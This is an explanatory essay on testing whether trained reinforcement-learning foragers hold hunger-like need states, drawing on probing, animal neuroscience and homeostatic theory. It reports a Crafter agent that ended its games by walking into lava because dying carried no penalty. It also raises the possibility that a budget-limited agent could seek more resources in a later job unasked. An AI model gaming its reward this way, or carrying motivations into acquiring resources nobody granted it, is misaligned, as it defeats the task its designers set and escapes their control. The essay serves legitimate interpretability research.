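# Testing trained agents for internal representations of resource levels and need states

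## Resource levels, need states and how a trained network could hold them

A foraging agent is a computer program that moves through a simulated world and must find food before its store runs out. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) built one in a simulator based on the video game Doom. Its food store is a single number, satiety, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls at a constant rate. Each object in the field adds 10 to 50 points or, if poisonous, subtracts 5 to 25. The agent dies when satiety reaches 0, and the simulation ends. An agent that never moves lasts 200 frames, a little under six seconds at normal playing speed.

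Trained agents survive far longer because they learn to approach food and avoid poison. An animal doing the same would be acting partly out of hunger, but behaviour alone can't show whether anything inside the agent corresponds to hunger. A program that approached every piece of food in view, whatever its satiety, would also stay alive without having anything that deserved to be called hunger. Finding out requires looking inside the network for whatever tracks satiety as it falls, and working out what that does.

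### Inside a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the goal as finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. When the policy is a neural network, it is called the policy network, and it takes in the agent's observations and selects its actions.

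Training sets the network's weights, which stay fixed in a finished agent. The activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, change from moment to moment. A state that changes with the food supply must therefore be held in the activations. The network that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* had 32,768 activations at a single point about halfway through.

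Recurrent networks carry certain activations, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next as a memory. A recurrent agent could in principle work out its satiety from what it has eaten and how long ago, even if satiety is not one of its inputs. Many agents also produce a value estimate, a prediction of future reward in which distant reward counts for less. In Murphy's example, with a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away counts as 0.86. The learning algorithm uses this prediction during training to judge how well actions turned out. In the common "actor-critic" design, a separate output picks the actions, so a quantity can show up clearly in the value estimate without affecting what the agent does.

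To find such a quantity, researchers use a probe, a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a known quantity from the network's activations. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) recorded the 512 numbers in a foraging agent's hidden state and fitted a linear model to predict the agent's position from them. They fitted it on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter. Researchers could look for satiety in the same way, by predicting food level instead of position. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations.

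Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs, to change what the agent does. Mini and colleagues did this in their maze, and also tried a cruder edit, setting one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value. After this edit, the agent often walked to the matching region of the maze and ignored the cheese, its goal in training.

### Four terms, one agent

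A resource level is the true amount of something the agent has, such as health, ammunition, remaining budget or, in the Doom forager, satiety. It is a variable in the simulator and exists whether or not the network represents it. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes its forager's energy level as "an engineered resource constraint" and disclaims any model of metabolism. The Doom forager's satiety is likewise not a model of physiology.

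A tracked quantity is a resource level that an observer can read from the activations, whatever its effect on behaviour. Sokoloski and colleagues compared networks with and without memory, gave some of each kind satiety as an extra input, and checked how well satiety predicted the value estimate. Satiety predicted it very well in networks that received the input, and not at all in networks with neither the input nor a memory. It was also predictive in recurrent networks without the input, which had built up an estimate of their own food store from experience. This probe is indirect, but the value estimate is a linear function of the network's last layer of activations, so those activations must contain information about satiety.

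The reward in this task equals satiety at every frame, so any decent forecast of future reward will rise and fall with satiety. A simple record of satiety would do the same, so it would be a mistake to call this tracking hunger.

A conditional rule makes one particular action depend on a resource level in one particular context, where a context is a task or setting defined by which actions relieve a deficit. Sokoloski and colleagues noticed that agents with the satiety input often stopped in front of food and waited, but only when satiety was already high. Satiety cannot exceed 100, so an agent that eats at 95 wastes most of the meal. These agents spent more than twice as much time standing still as agents without the input, and wasted much less food. The recurrent agents without the input carried information about their satiety, yet they wasted more food than the memoryless networks, which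 had no such information. At least for this behaviour, the recurrent agents seem not to have used the information they carried.

A need state is an internal variable that rises with a deficit and shifts many different behaviours towards relieving it, across contexts. In the Doom forager, it would grow as satiety falls and make the agent search more widely, stop waiting in front of food and take chances on objects it cannot tell from poison. If the agent were moved to a world where food comes from pressing a switch, and learned what the switch does, the same variable should make it press the switch. The agent's waiting in front of food does not show that it has such a variable. The Doom experiments used four sets of textures for the food, but the only way to raise satiety in all of them was to walk into something nourishing, so a need state and a handful of conditional rules would produce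 similar behaviour.

Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, found hidden states in simulated foragers that respond to the forager's stored resource. When they clamped those states, holding them at values typical of low reserves while the agent acted, the foragers drew together sooner. An internal variable therefore affected behaviour, but the evidence is partial because it covers only one behaviour and because an evolutionary algorithm produced the network by selecting among variants, without reinforcement learning.

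### Drive as distance from a set point

The idea of a need state comes from the study of animals, and there it has a precise form. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the psychologist Clark Hull, for whom a need was a deviation of the body from its best state and a drive was the process linking that need to motivated behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into mathematics. Give each internal variable h a set point s, its ideal level. The drive D is the distance of all the variables from their set points:

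D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free parameters that set how steeply drive rises as the deficit grows. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive, which is D before the outcome minus D after it.

With one variable, n = 4 and m = 2, drive is simply the squared distance. Take a set point of 100 and a meal of 20, and suppose for the moment that the level can go above 100:

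| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Worth of the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The same meal is worth three times as much at level 60 as at level 80, and to a full agent it is a punishment. The threefold difference comes from squaring the distance. With plain distance (n = m = 1), the meal would be worth 20 at both levels, and a hungrier agent would have no more reason to want it. In support of the steeper curve, Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that the longer rats have gone without food, the more effort they will put in for the next portion before giving up.

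One need can also reduce the value of meeting another. If water is added as a second variable with the same set point and also stands at 60, the meal that takes food from 60 to 80 is worth only about 613, roughly half its earlier value, because thirst accounts for much of the drive and food does not reduce thirst. Keramati and Gutkin count this as a strength of the theory, since hunger does suppress other appetites in animals.

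Keramati and Gutkin also tie the formula to survival. They prove that when later rewards are discounted, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that minimises discounted deviations from the set point. Without discounting, the drive reductions over a lifetime sum to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent could starve for most of its life, eat at the end and score as well as one that kept itself fed.

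### Why a need state has to be looked for

A reward like this would give some reason to expect an agent's network to represent deficits, but most agents do not learn from one. In standard reinforcement learning, as Yoshida and colleagues note, the designer fixes the reward in advance, and usually bases it on the task. The door-and-key puzzles that Metoyer (2026) used in *Satisfied, Not Solving* are typical. They reward the agent for reaching the goal, a little more for reaching it quickly, and otherwise not at all. Metoyer had to add a squared-drive reward by hand. Even the Doom forager, whose reward is its satiety, has no homeostatic set point. Raising satiety from 60 to 80 adds 20 to the reward on each following frame, exactly as raising it from 80 to 100 does, so any extra urgency in a hungry agent must come from the risk of dying.

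A network can use information about needs when researchers supply it. In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021) define motivation as a change in the expected value of a reward that depends on current need. For example, rats normally avoid very salty food but seek it when short of sodium. Their simulated agent moved between four rooms offering water, food, sleep and play. The need for each grew while the agent was elsewhere and dropped to zero when it arrived, and each reward was multiplied by the matching need. Networks that received the four needs as input learned to travel round all the rooms when that earned the most reward, and they changed course as the needs changed, without any change to their weights. When that input was blanked out, only one of 41 networks learned the full tour, and most shuttled between two rooms. The researchers had built the needs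 into both the input and the reward, however, and whether anything similar appears unprompted still has to be tested. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an environment in which food restores energy but earns no direct reward, to see whether agents learn to keep their energy stable anyway.

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player has health, food, water and energy. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a Crafter agent that earned 1 point for each first-time achievement, such as collecting a diamond, and gained or lost 0.1 with each change in health. They then added or removed nearby water in saved game states and measured how the agent's value estimate changed. In 82% of cases, nearby water added the most value when the agent's own water and health were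 both low. The figure for food was 83%. The homeostatic formula predicts this pattern, but the agent's reward had no term for thirst, so the pattern could easily mislead a researcher.

Yet 69% of the agent's games ended with it walking into lava. In 99.2% of those cases food, water or energy was at 2 or less out of 9, and in more than half the agent still had full health. The significance of the 99.2% depends on how often levels were that low at other times, but the agent had a clear incentive to walk into lava. Dying that way carried no penalty, while starving slowly lost it 0.1 of reward for every point of health. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava. According to its value estimate, the agent had valued water much as a thirsty animal would, but when supplies ran low it ended the game, whereas a need state should have led it to look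 for water.

### What hangs on the answer

People ask about need states because they want to know whether long reinforcement training gives an agent lasting motivations or only skill at particular tasks. The difference would matter most in new settings. A rule about waiting in front of food is useless where there is no food to wait for, so an agent with only such rules should be harmless there, or at least aimless. An agent with a need state would still have the need and would look for new ways to meet it. Mini and colleagues give this as their reason for studying goals inside the network, since knowing them should make behaviour in new settings easier to predict. Their own maze agent gives reason for caution, because it was trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner and sometimes still went there when the researchers put the cheese elsewhere.

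*Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes an agent that pursues one supplied objective for days and then stops from an agent in which some drive-related state outlasts the task and influences the next one. The two could look identical from outside during the first task, so working for a long time isn't evidence of such a state. Suppose an agent with a spending limit becomes more careful as its money runs down. If it is following a conditional rule, the effect ends with the job, whereas a need state may leave the agent inclined to get more budget when it starts the next job, whether or not anyone asked it to.

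## What evidence would show a need state and not just a tracked quantity

A probe that read the Doom forager's satiety from its hidden state would supply only the first piece of evidence for a need state. The full list, in rising order of strength, is:

1. A probe can decode the resource level from the activations.
2. The decoded quantity is more than a copy of the current input.
3. Changing it changes behaviour.
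4. The effect grows with the deficit.
5. It lasts after the input that triggered it has gone.
6. One variable shifts several behaviours, including new ways of relieving the deficit.

Decoding an agent's food level is easy, but the result is also easy to misinterpret. Food stores tend to run down over an episode, so a probe that only detects elapsed time will predict them fairly well. If the screen shows the food level, the agent's early layers will encode it whether or not any later processing depends on it. Researchers can control for elapsed time by comparing episodes at the same time step but with different food levels, and for copying from the screen by blanking the display. The recurrent Doom foragers without a satiety input had no display to copy, so they already satisfy the second control.

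Intervening on the variable shows whether the agent uses a level or merely stores it. The next two requirements, grading and persistence, are weaker than their place in the list suggests. A conditional rule can also be graded, as when an agent waits longer in front of food the fuller it is, and a record of satiety can last a whole episode without affecting behavior. Grading is also hard to interpret in an agent that plans ahead. In a simulation that Yoshida and colleagues describe, an agent learned to shiver at a bell that came before the cold, while its temperature was still normal. Acting before there is any deficit is therefore no evidence against a need state.

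Most of the weight falls on the last item, and the reason for that is an old argument in psychology.

### One variable or many links

In the 1950s the psychologist Neal Miller defended drive as an "intervening variable", a quantity that nobody observes directly but that stands between observed causes and observed effects. For example, going without water, eating dry food and receiving an injection of salt solution all make a rat thirsty. A thirsty rat presses a lever more often for water, drinks more of it, and tolerates more bitter quinine in it. A theory without thirst has to link every cause to every effect, which takes 3 × 3 = 9 links, while a theory with thirst in the middle takes 3 + 3 = 6. With ten causes and ten effects, the theories need 100 and 20 links. With two of each, both need 4, so two causes and two effects give no reason to suppose that anything stands between them.

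Nine separate links between three causes and three behaviours would allow any pattern of effects, but a single thirst variable between them allows only some. If every cause works through thirst, and more thirst always means more of each behaviour, then two causes that raise lever pressing equally must have produced equal thirst, so they must also raise drinking equally. In the simplest case, the effect of cause i on behaviour j is aᵢ × bⱼ, where aᵢ is the thirst that the cause produces and bⱼ is how strongly the behaviour responds to thirst. This gives six numbers, but one only sets the units of thirst, so the nine effects depend on five free numbers. An experimenter can measure all nine effects and check whether they fit this formula.

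Simplicity alone doesn't show that an intervening variable exists. In *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, Clatterbuck points out that formal trade-offs between fit and complexity show the advantages of a model with intervening variables but don't provide a test for them. The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed an empirical test in *Black box inference* (1998) and later applied the idea to whether chimpanzees understand what others see. As *Snipping or Editing?* describes it, researchers would give the animals two tasks. If one internal variable affects performance on both, the animals' performance on one should be positively associated with their performance on the other.

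Researchers could test a forager by holding its true satiety at 40 and checking whether the episodes in which it searches unusually far tend to be the ones in which it also takes chances on doubtful food. If each behaviour depended on the true level through its own link, fixing that level should remove the correlation between them. A shared internal estimate that was sometimes too high and sometimes too low would make them vary together. A confusing landscape could have the same effect, so researchers also need to control the landscape.

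The argument has a gap when applied to networks. An agent could store its food level once and have three separate rules that use it. That agent would also have six links and pass Sober's test, but it would have only a tracked quantity and three conditional rules. It would have no tendency to add to those rules, so nothing would connect the stored level to a fourth way of getting food if one appeared.

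The ethologist Robert Hinde objected to this argument because different measures of one supposed drive often disagree. Some of the best evidence for this came from Miller's laboratory. Rats with damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus, a small brain region, ate far more than normal rats when food was free, but they worked less hard for food and were quicker to refuse it when it tasted bitter. A single hunger level can't explain this pattern, since it would have to be higher than normal to explain the overeating and lower than normal to explain the rest. If such cases are common, "hunger" is just a convenient name for a collection of separate mechanisms.

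The usual reply is that each measure has causes of its own besides the drive. How much a rat eats depends partly on the mechanism that makes it stop, and damage to that mechanism could make it overeat when it isn't especially hungry. Work on thirst shows that one source can also have separable effects. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* reports that stimulating cells that respond to fluid imbalance is enough to cause drinking and cardiovascular changes, and to reinforce whatever behaviour brings relief. The signal travels from these cells along at least three parallel pathways, and the cardiovascular and behavioural effects depend on different ones. Damage to one pathway could therefore make the measures disagree even though the same cells caused all the effects.

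This reply works only if researchers can identify the common cause without relying on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Otherwise it can excuse any disagreement. Schultheiss and Wirth (2018) describe the same circularity in the study of aggression, where researchers infer an aggressive drive from aggressive acts and then use the drive to explain those acts. They see biological measurement as a way to avoid this. Researchers studying a neural network are even better placed because they can read and change every activation, so they can test Hinde's objection directly. If clamping a supposed hunger variable makes the agent search further but doesn't change its willingness to take risks, the variable represents something narrower than hunger.

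### Turning thirst and hunger on

In animals, researchers have changed the internal variable directly. Thirst suits this because a mouse goes from thirsty to sated within a single session while the cues around it stay the same. *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (Allen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from nearly 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice. The mice were taught that licking after one odour brought water and licking after another brought nothing. On average, a mouse worked for about 226 trials before it lost interest, and the researchers then presented the same odours for about 78 more.

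Thirst could be decoded from neural activity almost everywhere it was recorded. In 35% of the neurons, the firing rate before the odour arrived rose or fell with satiety. Linear decoders, the neuroscience equivalent of probes, could tell a thirsty mouse from a sated one using only activity from this period, when there was no cue to respond to. But every session ran from thirsty to sated, so the decoders might instead have detected tiredness, boredom or anything else that builds up over time.

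Allen and colleagues made seven sated mice thirsty again by using light to stimulate thirst-sensing neurons in the hypothalamus. The mice went back to licking for water, and they stopped when the stimulation stopped. Of the neurons whose firing had slowed as the mice became sated, 67% sped up again. Of those that had sped up, 71% slowed down. Tiredness can't explain this reversal, because the mice had only been getting more tired.

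The recovery was incomplete. Activity across the brain returned roughly to where it had been just before the mice lost interest, not to its level at the start. Decoders classified the mice as thirsty from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, but as sated from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. The paper suggests this may be because the medial prefrontal cortex has access to memories of recent drinking. The mice still licked for water. Probes can therefore give opposite answers in different parts of a system, and only an intervention will show which part the behaviour depends on.

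The only useful thing these mice could do was lick. A 2017 experiment by Allen, DeNardo and colleagues, reported in Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*, had already shown that stimulating one group of cells could have a graded effect on more than one behaviour. It targeted neurons in the median preoptic nucleus, part of the same thirst circuit, that become active during dehydration. When the researchers stimulated them, mice drank and pressed a lever for water, both at rates that rose with the frequency of stimulation. The mice would also press a lever to pause the stimulation, so it was evidently unpleasant.

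Hunger has a comparable switch in AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that become more active when a mouse is short of food. In 2011 Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson showed that stimulating these neurons with light makes mice eat voraciously within minutes, with no training. The mice ate more when more of the neurons responded to light and when the pulses came faster.

### New value for an old cue

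A sceptic could still explain the licking and the lever pressing with rules. A mouse that learns to press a lever for water while thirsty may form a direct link between thirst and that lever, which would not help it anywhere else. Psychologists use a standard procedure, outcome devaluation, to tell a habit from an action that depends on the value of its result. They train an animal to press a lever for food, then reduce the food's value by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness away from the lever. Then they return the lever but deliver no food, because an animal that tasted the food again could learn during the test that it is now worth less. If the animal presses less than before, its pressing must depend on the food's present value, and if it presses as much as ever, the pressing is a habit.

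Filling an artificial forager's store to see whether it stops working for food proves little if the agent trained at every level from 0 to 100. It will have had plenty of practice at being full, and a conditional rule would be enough to make it stop. A more telling test has to use a combination of need and cue that is new to the agent.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, raised the value of something their animals had only ever disliked. Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever came out of the wall, a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater would be squirted into their mouths. A second lever came before sugar solution, and a third came before nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

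After at least fifty pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a shortage of sodium, a condition the animals had never been in before. The next day the levers appeared again, but without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They had not yet tasted the strong salt solution in this state, so they had no experience of liking it. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the lever that had not been paired with a solution, which rules out a general increase in excitement. Several days later, with their sodium restored, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, still without having tasted the strong solution since the injections.

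This is awkward for any theory in which a cue simply accumulates a value from past outcomes, as it does in the basic form of reinforcement learning. On such a theory the rats should have gone on avoiding the lever until a few pleasant mouthfuls had corrected the figure. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the pull of a cue is worked out afresh at each encounter:

pull = (r + log κ) + discounted value of what follows

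Here r is the learned value and κ represents the current bodily state. When the state is the same as in training, κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value does not change. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and nothing of value follows. If sodium shortage raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the lever's adjusted value becomes about +1 without any new learning.

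In this account, a need changes how strongly particular cues motivate an animal. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that food, or a sign of food, strongly motivates a hungry animal and motivates a sated one much less. Brain activity in a separate group of rats fits this idea, since several reward-related regions were more active when a salt shortage was combined with the salt lever than during the shortage alone. A researcher who clamps an agent's need variable in an empty room may therefore see no effect, because the room contains nothing for the agent to want.

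It is less clear how much to require of a network based on this evidence. These rats had never been short of salt, but their ancestors had, and evolution had presumably prepared the rats for it. A network has only its training, so if it passed a comparable test, it would probably have learned something general from practice with other shortages and cues.

Rats don't always pass this kind of test either. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier experiments in which rats newly short of salt did not perform the actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it while short of it. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* discusses a similar case, in which rats behaved as if they did not know that sugar-water is especially good when they are thirsty, unless they had already drunk it while thirsty. Robinson and Berridge think the distinctive lever explains why the rats in their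 own study passed. Nobody concludes from the failures that rats have no thirst. Success on a new combination of need and action is therefore strong evidence for a need state, but failure is weak evidence against one, at least until the agent has had a chance to sample the outcome while in need.

### How long a state should last

A hungry animal stays hungry when food goes out of sight. The most detailed measurements of that kind of persistence concern aggression, which behaves like a lasting internal state although it isn't a response to a deficit. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) reanalysed recordings from male mice that had met intruders in their cages. The recorded neurons were in part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, the structure whose damage caused the puzzling behaviour of Miller's rats. Few of these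 neurons fired specifically during attacks, so the researchers fitted a model that divides the activity of the whole population into components, each with its own time constant. With a time constant of τ seconds, a fraction e^(−t/τ) of the activity is left t seconds after the input stops. After 30 seconds, almost nothing remains if τ is 5, but 74% remains if τ is 100.

In each of six mice, one component changed far more slowly than the others, with an estimated time constant of more than 100 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mice sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while they mounted it to assert dominance and 0.82 while they attacked. Attacks lasted about five seconds, but the component stayed high between them and took tens of seconds to fade after the intruder had gone. The animals' movements and positions accounted for only 28% of its variation, so it did not simply track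 them. Across 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking, and differences in the time constant accounted for 77% of the variation between animals in time spent attacking.

All of this evidence is correlational, and Nair and colleagues call for experiments that disturb the activity directly. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports one. The mice couldn't fight because their heads were held still under a microscope, so they watched other mice fight, which produces the same slow component. Once the fighters had gone, the researchers stimulated five of the neurons that contributed most to that component, for two seconds at a time. Activity rose with each pulse, levelling off after the third, and stayed up for the twenty seconds between pulses. When they stimulated five neurons from a fast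 component instead, the activity died away after each pulse.

So the persistence comes from the circuit itself and not from a lingering stimulus. The stimulated mice showed no obvious change in behaviour, so this doesn't establish that the persistent activity makes a mouse aggressive, but two other findings suggest that it might. Nair and colleagues note that stimulating the wider population of these neurons with increasing strength causes sniffing, then mounting, then attack. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that an animal that has just faced one intruder attacks a second one sooner during the minutes when activity in this region remains high.

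Thirst behaved differently in the experiments by Allen and colleagues, where sated mice stopped licking once the stimulation ended. Ordinary thirst lasts because the body keeps signaling a lack of water, and it should end when the lack does. A test should therefore require a need state to persist while the deficit continues but its signs are hidden, and should not require it to outlast the deficit.

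It is reasonable to test whether a recurrent agent maintains its estimate of a resource level without input if it never observes that level directly, because it can store the estimate only in its hidden state. In one of their networks, Shuvaev and colleagues found two groups of units with opposite responses to reward and punishment, connected in a way that maintained motivation-related values when the input was missing. An agent that sees its food level on every frame doesn't need such a mechanism, so not finding one would be very weak evidence against a need state.

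Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are the difficult case because they can access earlier input directly. An agent whose input showed $12 left twenty steps ago can retrieve that figure for each spending decision without representing it in between. Researchers have found that directions for emotions in a language model mostly reflect the current passage rather than a lasting mood. If the standard were one activation that stays high throughout, these agents would fail because of their architecture, regardless of their motivation.

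A better standard for these agents is persistent influence. Long after the message about the $12, and with nothing in the latest input to recall it, the same internal variable should rise whenever money becomes relevant and stop rising once the agent has funds again. An agent that passed this test would act on its need as steadily as one that stored it. The two differ in what can erase the need. Deleting the message from the agent's record would remove a need that the agent works out afresh each time, but it might leave one that had already shaped the agent's later plans. This matters for the worry that motivations carry over from one job to the next, because many systems start each job with a clean record.

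### Three hypothetical foragers

Three hypothetical agents with known workings can illustrate how the evidence fits together. Each is a recurrent forager with a food store that runs from 0 to 100 and no gauge showing its level. The first, the tracker, keeps an accurate estimate of its store, which affects only its value estimate. The second, the rule-follower, keeps the same estimate and waits in front of food whenever the estimate is above 80. The third has a need state that affects everything it does about food. All three can learn within an episode what a new object does.

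| Test | Tracker | Conditional rule | Need state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the food level from the hidden state | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Decode it when the current frame gives no clue | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Clamp the internal variable to "nearly empty" while the store is full | No change in behaviour | Stops waiting in front of food | Stops waiting, searches further and risks doubtful food |
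| Clamp it at steps from "full" to "nearly empty" | No change | One switch, at 80 | Effects grow step by step |
| Hide all food for a minute, then bring it back | Estimate survives, with no effect | Estimate survives and still controls waiting | Variable survives and still affects every food-related behaviour |
| Teach it while full that a switch delivers food, then lower the store | Presses no more than before | Presses no more than before | Presses more from the first opportunity |
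| Teach it the switch while hungry, fill the store, then disconnect the switch | Presses as before | Presses as before | Presses less at once |

These agents give the same results in the first two rows. Clamping distinguishes the tracker from the need-state agent. It also seems to distinguish the rule-follower, but only because that agent has a single rule. If it had ten graded rules that all used the same estimate, it would match the need-state agent in every row through the hidden-food row. Only the two rows with the switch would still separate them, since no rule from training involves a switch.

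Trained agents will probably be less clear-cut than these. One might press the switch when it is hungry but never trade wood for food, even though it has learned that both lead to a meal. For such an agent, it is useful to report which behaviours changed when the researcher changed the variable, by how much, and which of them the agent had never practised in that state of need. Simply calling the variable "hunger" would hide that it doesn't affect trading.

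## Choosing the agent and the environment

The three hypothetical foragers all had a memory, which they needed to keep an estimate of their food stores. They also had no food gauge, because with one they would all pass the first test trivially. Researchers decide whether an agent has a memory and a gauge before training it, and a better probe can't make up for a bad choice afterwards.

### What the agent can know

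*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) extends Crafter into a fast survival game. In its symbolic version, the agent receives 8,268 numbers at each step, one of which is its food level divided by ten. The network's first layer takes weighted sums of all these inputs, so the food level affects hundreds of activations. A probe would probably recover it even from a network with random weights. When the agent can see its food level, a successful probe therefore shows little more than that this input reaches the activations.

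Tests are more informative when the agent's resource level is hidden but the agent could work it out. Cho, Lee and Yoon built a small world of this kind for *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification* (2021). At each step the agent meets a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, shown as a handwritten digit, and it can stay, run or eat. Hunger rises by 0.05 a step, or 0.15 if the agent runs, and a meal resets it to 0. Sickness rises when the agent runs or eats rotten food, and falls when it stays put. The agent dies if either variable reaches 1. It sees both values only on the first step.

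Cho and colleagues also trained one agent that always saw both values and another that never did. On average, the agent that always saw them survived for about 40 steps, the one that never did survived for fewer than 20, and the one that had to remember them came close to 40. This comparison is worth making before any probing, because if seeing the values doesn't help an agent, it has no reason to use them, and that environment is a poor place to look for a need state.

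The remembering agent's internal estimates had a correlation of 0.977 with true hunger and 0.945 with true sickness, but the setup made high correlations easier to reach. The recurrent part of the network had only two outputs, and the true values replaced them on the first step, which trained the rest of the network to treat those two numbers as hunger and sickness. Hunger was also easy to track because, after the first meal, it was just the number of steps since the last meal, with running steps counted three times. The recurrent Doom foragers of Sokoloski and colleagues had no part of the network set aside for such estimates, so they are better evidence that a network will build an estimate unprompted.

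An agent with neither a gauge nor a memory can't track its resource level, but a probe may still succeed on it because the level is correlated with what is on screen. For example, an agent surrounded by cows has probably eaten lately. Training an agent without a gauge or memory as a control is worthwhile because its probe score shows roughly how much of any other agent's score could come from the screen image alone.

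Some environments show the agent only part of the resource level. In the battery task in *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016), the charge runs from 0 to 100, but the agent sees only which of 20 bands it falls in. Craftax shows food in whole points and hides the timer that counts down to the loss of the next point. A probe that recovers the hidden part, such as the timer, has found something the agent did not copy from the current display. Such environments are therefore useful even to a researcher who cannot remove the gauge.

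A network with memory may not learn to use it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five types of recurrent network in a maze where the agent learns at the start which way the treasure lies and must remember this down a long corridor. Specifying the agent's exact situation in the 50-step version takes 6.7 bits of information. No network whose hidden state carried fewer than 5 bits reached the best score, and the LSTM, a widely used type, had difficulty performing well. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher picked a network that never learned the task properly.

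### What the reward depends on

If the reward depends directly on the resource level, a network trained to predict reward has to represent that level, even if the agent behaves identically when full and when starving. This could happen in Cho and colleagues' agent, which has no separate policy and takes the action with the highest estimated value. If hunger lowered its estimates for staying, running and eating from 30, 29 and 28 to 10, 9 and 8, the agent would stay whether or not it was hungry. A probe would easily detect hunger even though it had no effect on the choice.

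In actor-critic agents, the actor, which picks actions, and the critic, which estimates value, often share most of a network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the critic's training signal dominates, the shared part may become good at predicting value and poor at improving the policy. A representation of a resource level found in the shared part could therefore be there only because it helps the critic estimate value.

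One remedy is to train the actor and critic as separate networks and probe the actor. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between them with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs to know whether the current part is defective, but the critic also needs to know how many parts are left, because it predicts future reward. Similarly, an amount of food affects the predicted reward whether or not it affects the next action.

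Garcin and colleagues found that separate actor and critic networks specialise. In agents trained on a set of video games, they measured how much information a network's activations shared from one moment to the next. Compared with a shared network, this was 324% higher in the critic and 96% lower in the actor. Because a food level changes slowly, this suggests that a separate actor will tend to drop it unless it is useful for choosing actions. However, information about value rose in both networks, by 41% in the critic and 37% in the actor. A level found in a separate actor is therefore more likely to affect behaviour, but an intervention is still needed to confirm that it does.

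Rewarding survival makes the link less direct but doesn't remove it. Cho and colleagues gave their agent 1 point for every step it stayed alive, so its value estimates were forecasts of how long it would live, which depends on hunger. In Crafter, the agent earns one point each for the first cow it eats, the first plant it eats, its first drink and the first time it wakes from sleep. Food, water and rest earn no other direct reward, but they still matter because running out of any of them lowers the agent's health, and death ends its chance to earn more.

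A resource level can also be irrelevant to the agent's task. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables to their mazes that drifted at random and affected neither reward nor the best action. The network's information about these variables fell during training. But with four of them, the network still held more information about them than about its situation in the maze, because there was more to know about them. So a probe can succeed on a quantity even while training is reducing the network's information about it. Running the same probe on earlier versions of the agent helps, since a rising score suggests that training is building the representation and a falling one suggests a leftover.

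For studying need states, it is probably best to reward the agent for some other task, so that the resource level matters only because the agent has to stay alive to do that task. The reward then gives the actor no direct reason to represent food. The risk is that staying alive may not matter enough. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, gave Crafter no penalty for dying, on the grounds that losing health already reduces reward. This can go wrong, as it did with Naderi and colleagues' agent, which kept walking into lava when its supplies ran low.

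### ForageWorld

ForageWorld, built by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, comes close to a suitable set-up. It is a modified version of Craftax in which the agent lives on a 96 × 96 grid and sees only a 9 × 11 window around itself. Cows provide food, but they spawn in fixed places and run out as the agent eats them, so the agent has to leave a patch and come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators chase the agent when they see it. At every step, the agent observes its four bodily variables: health, food, drink and energy.

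The reward at each step is:

0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

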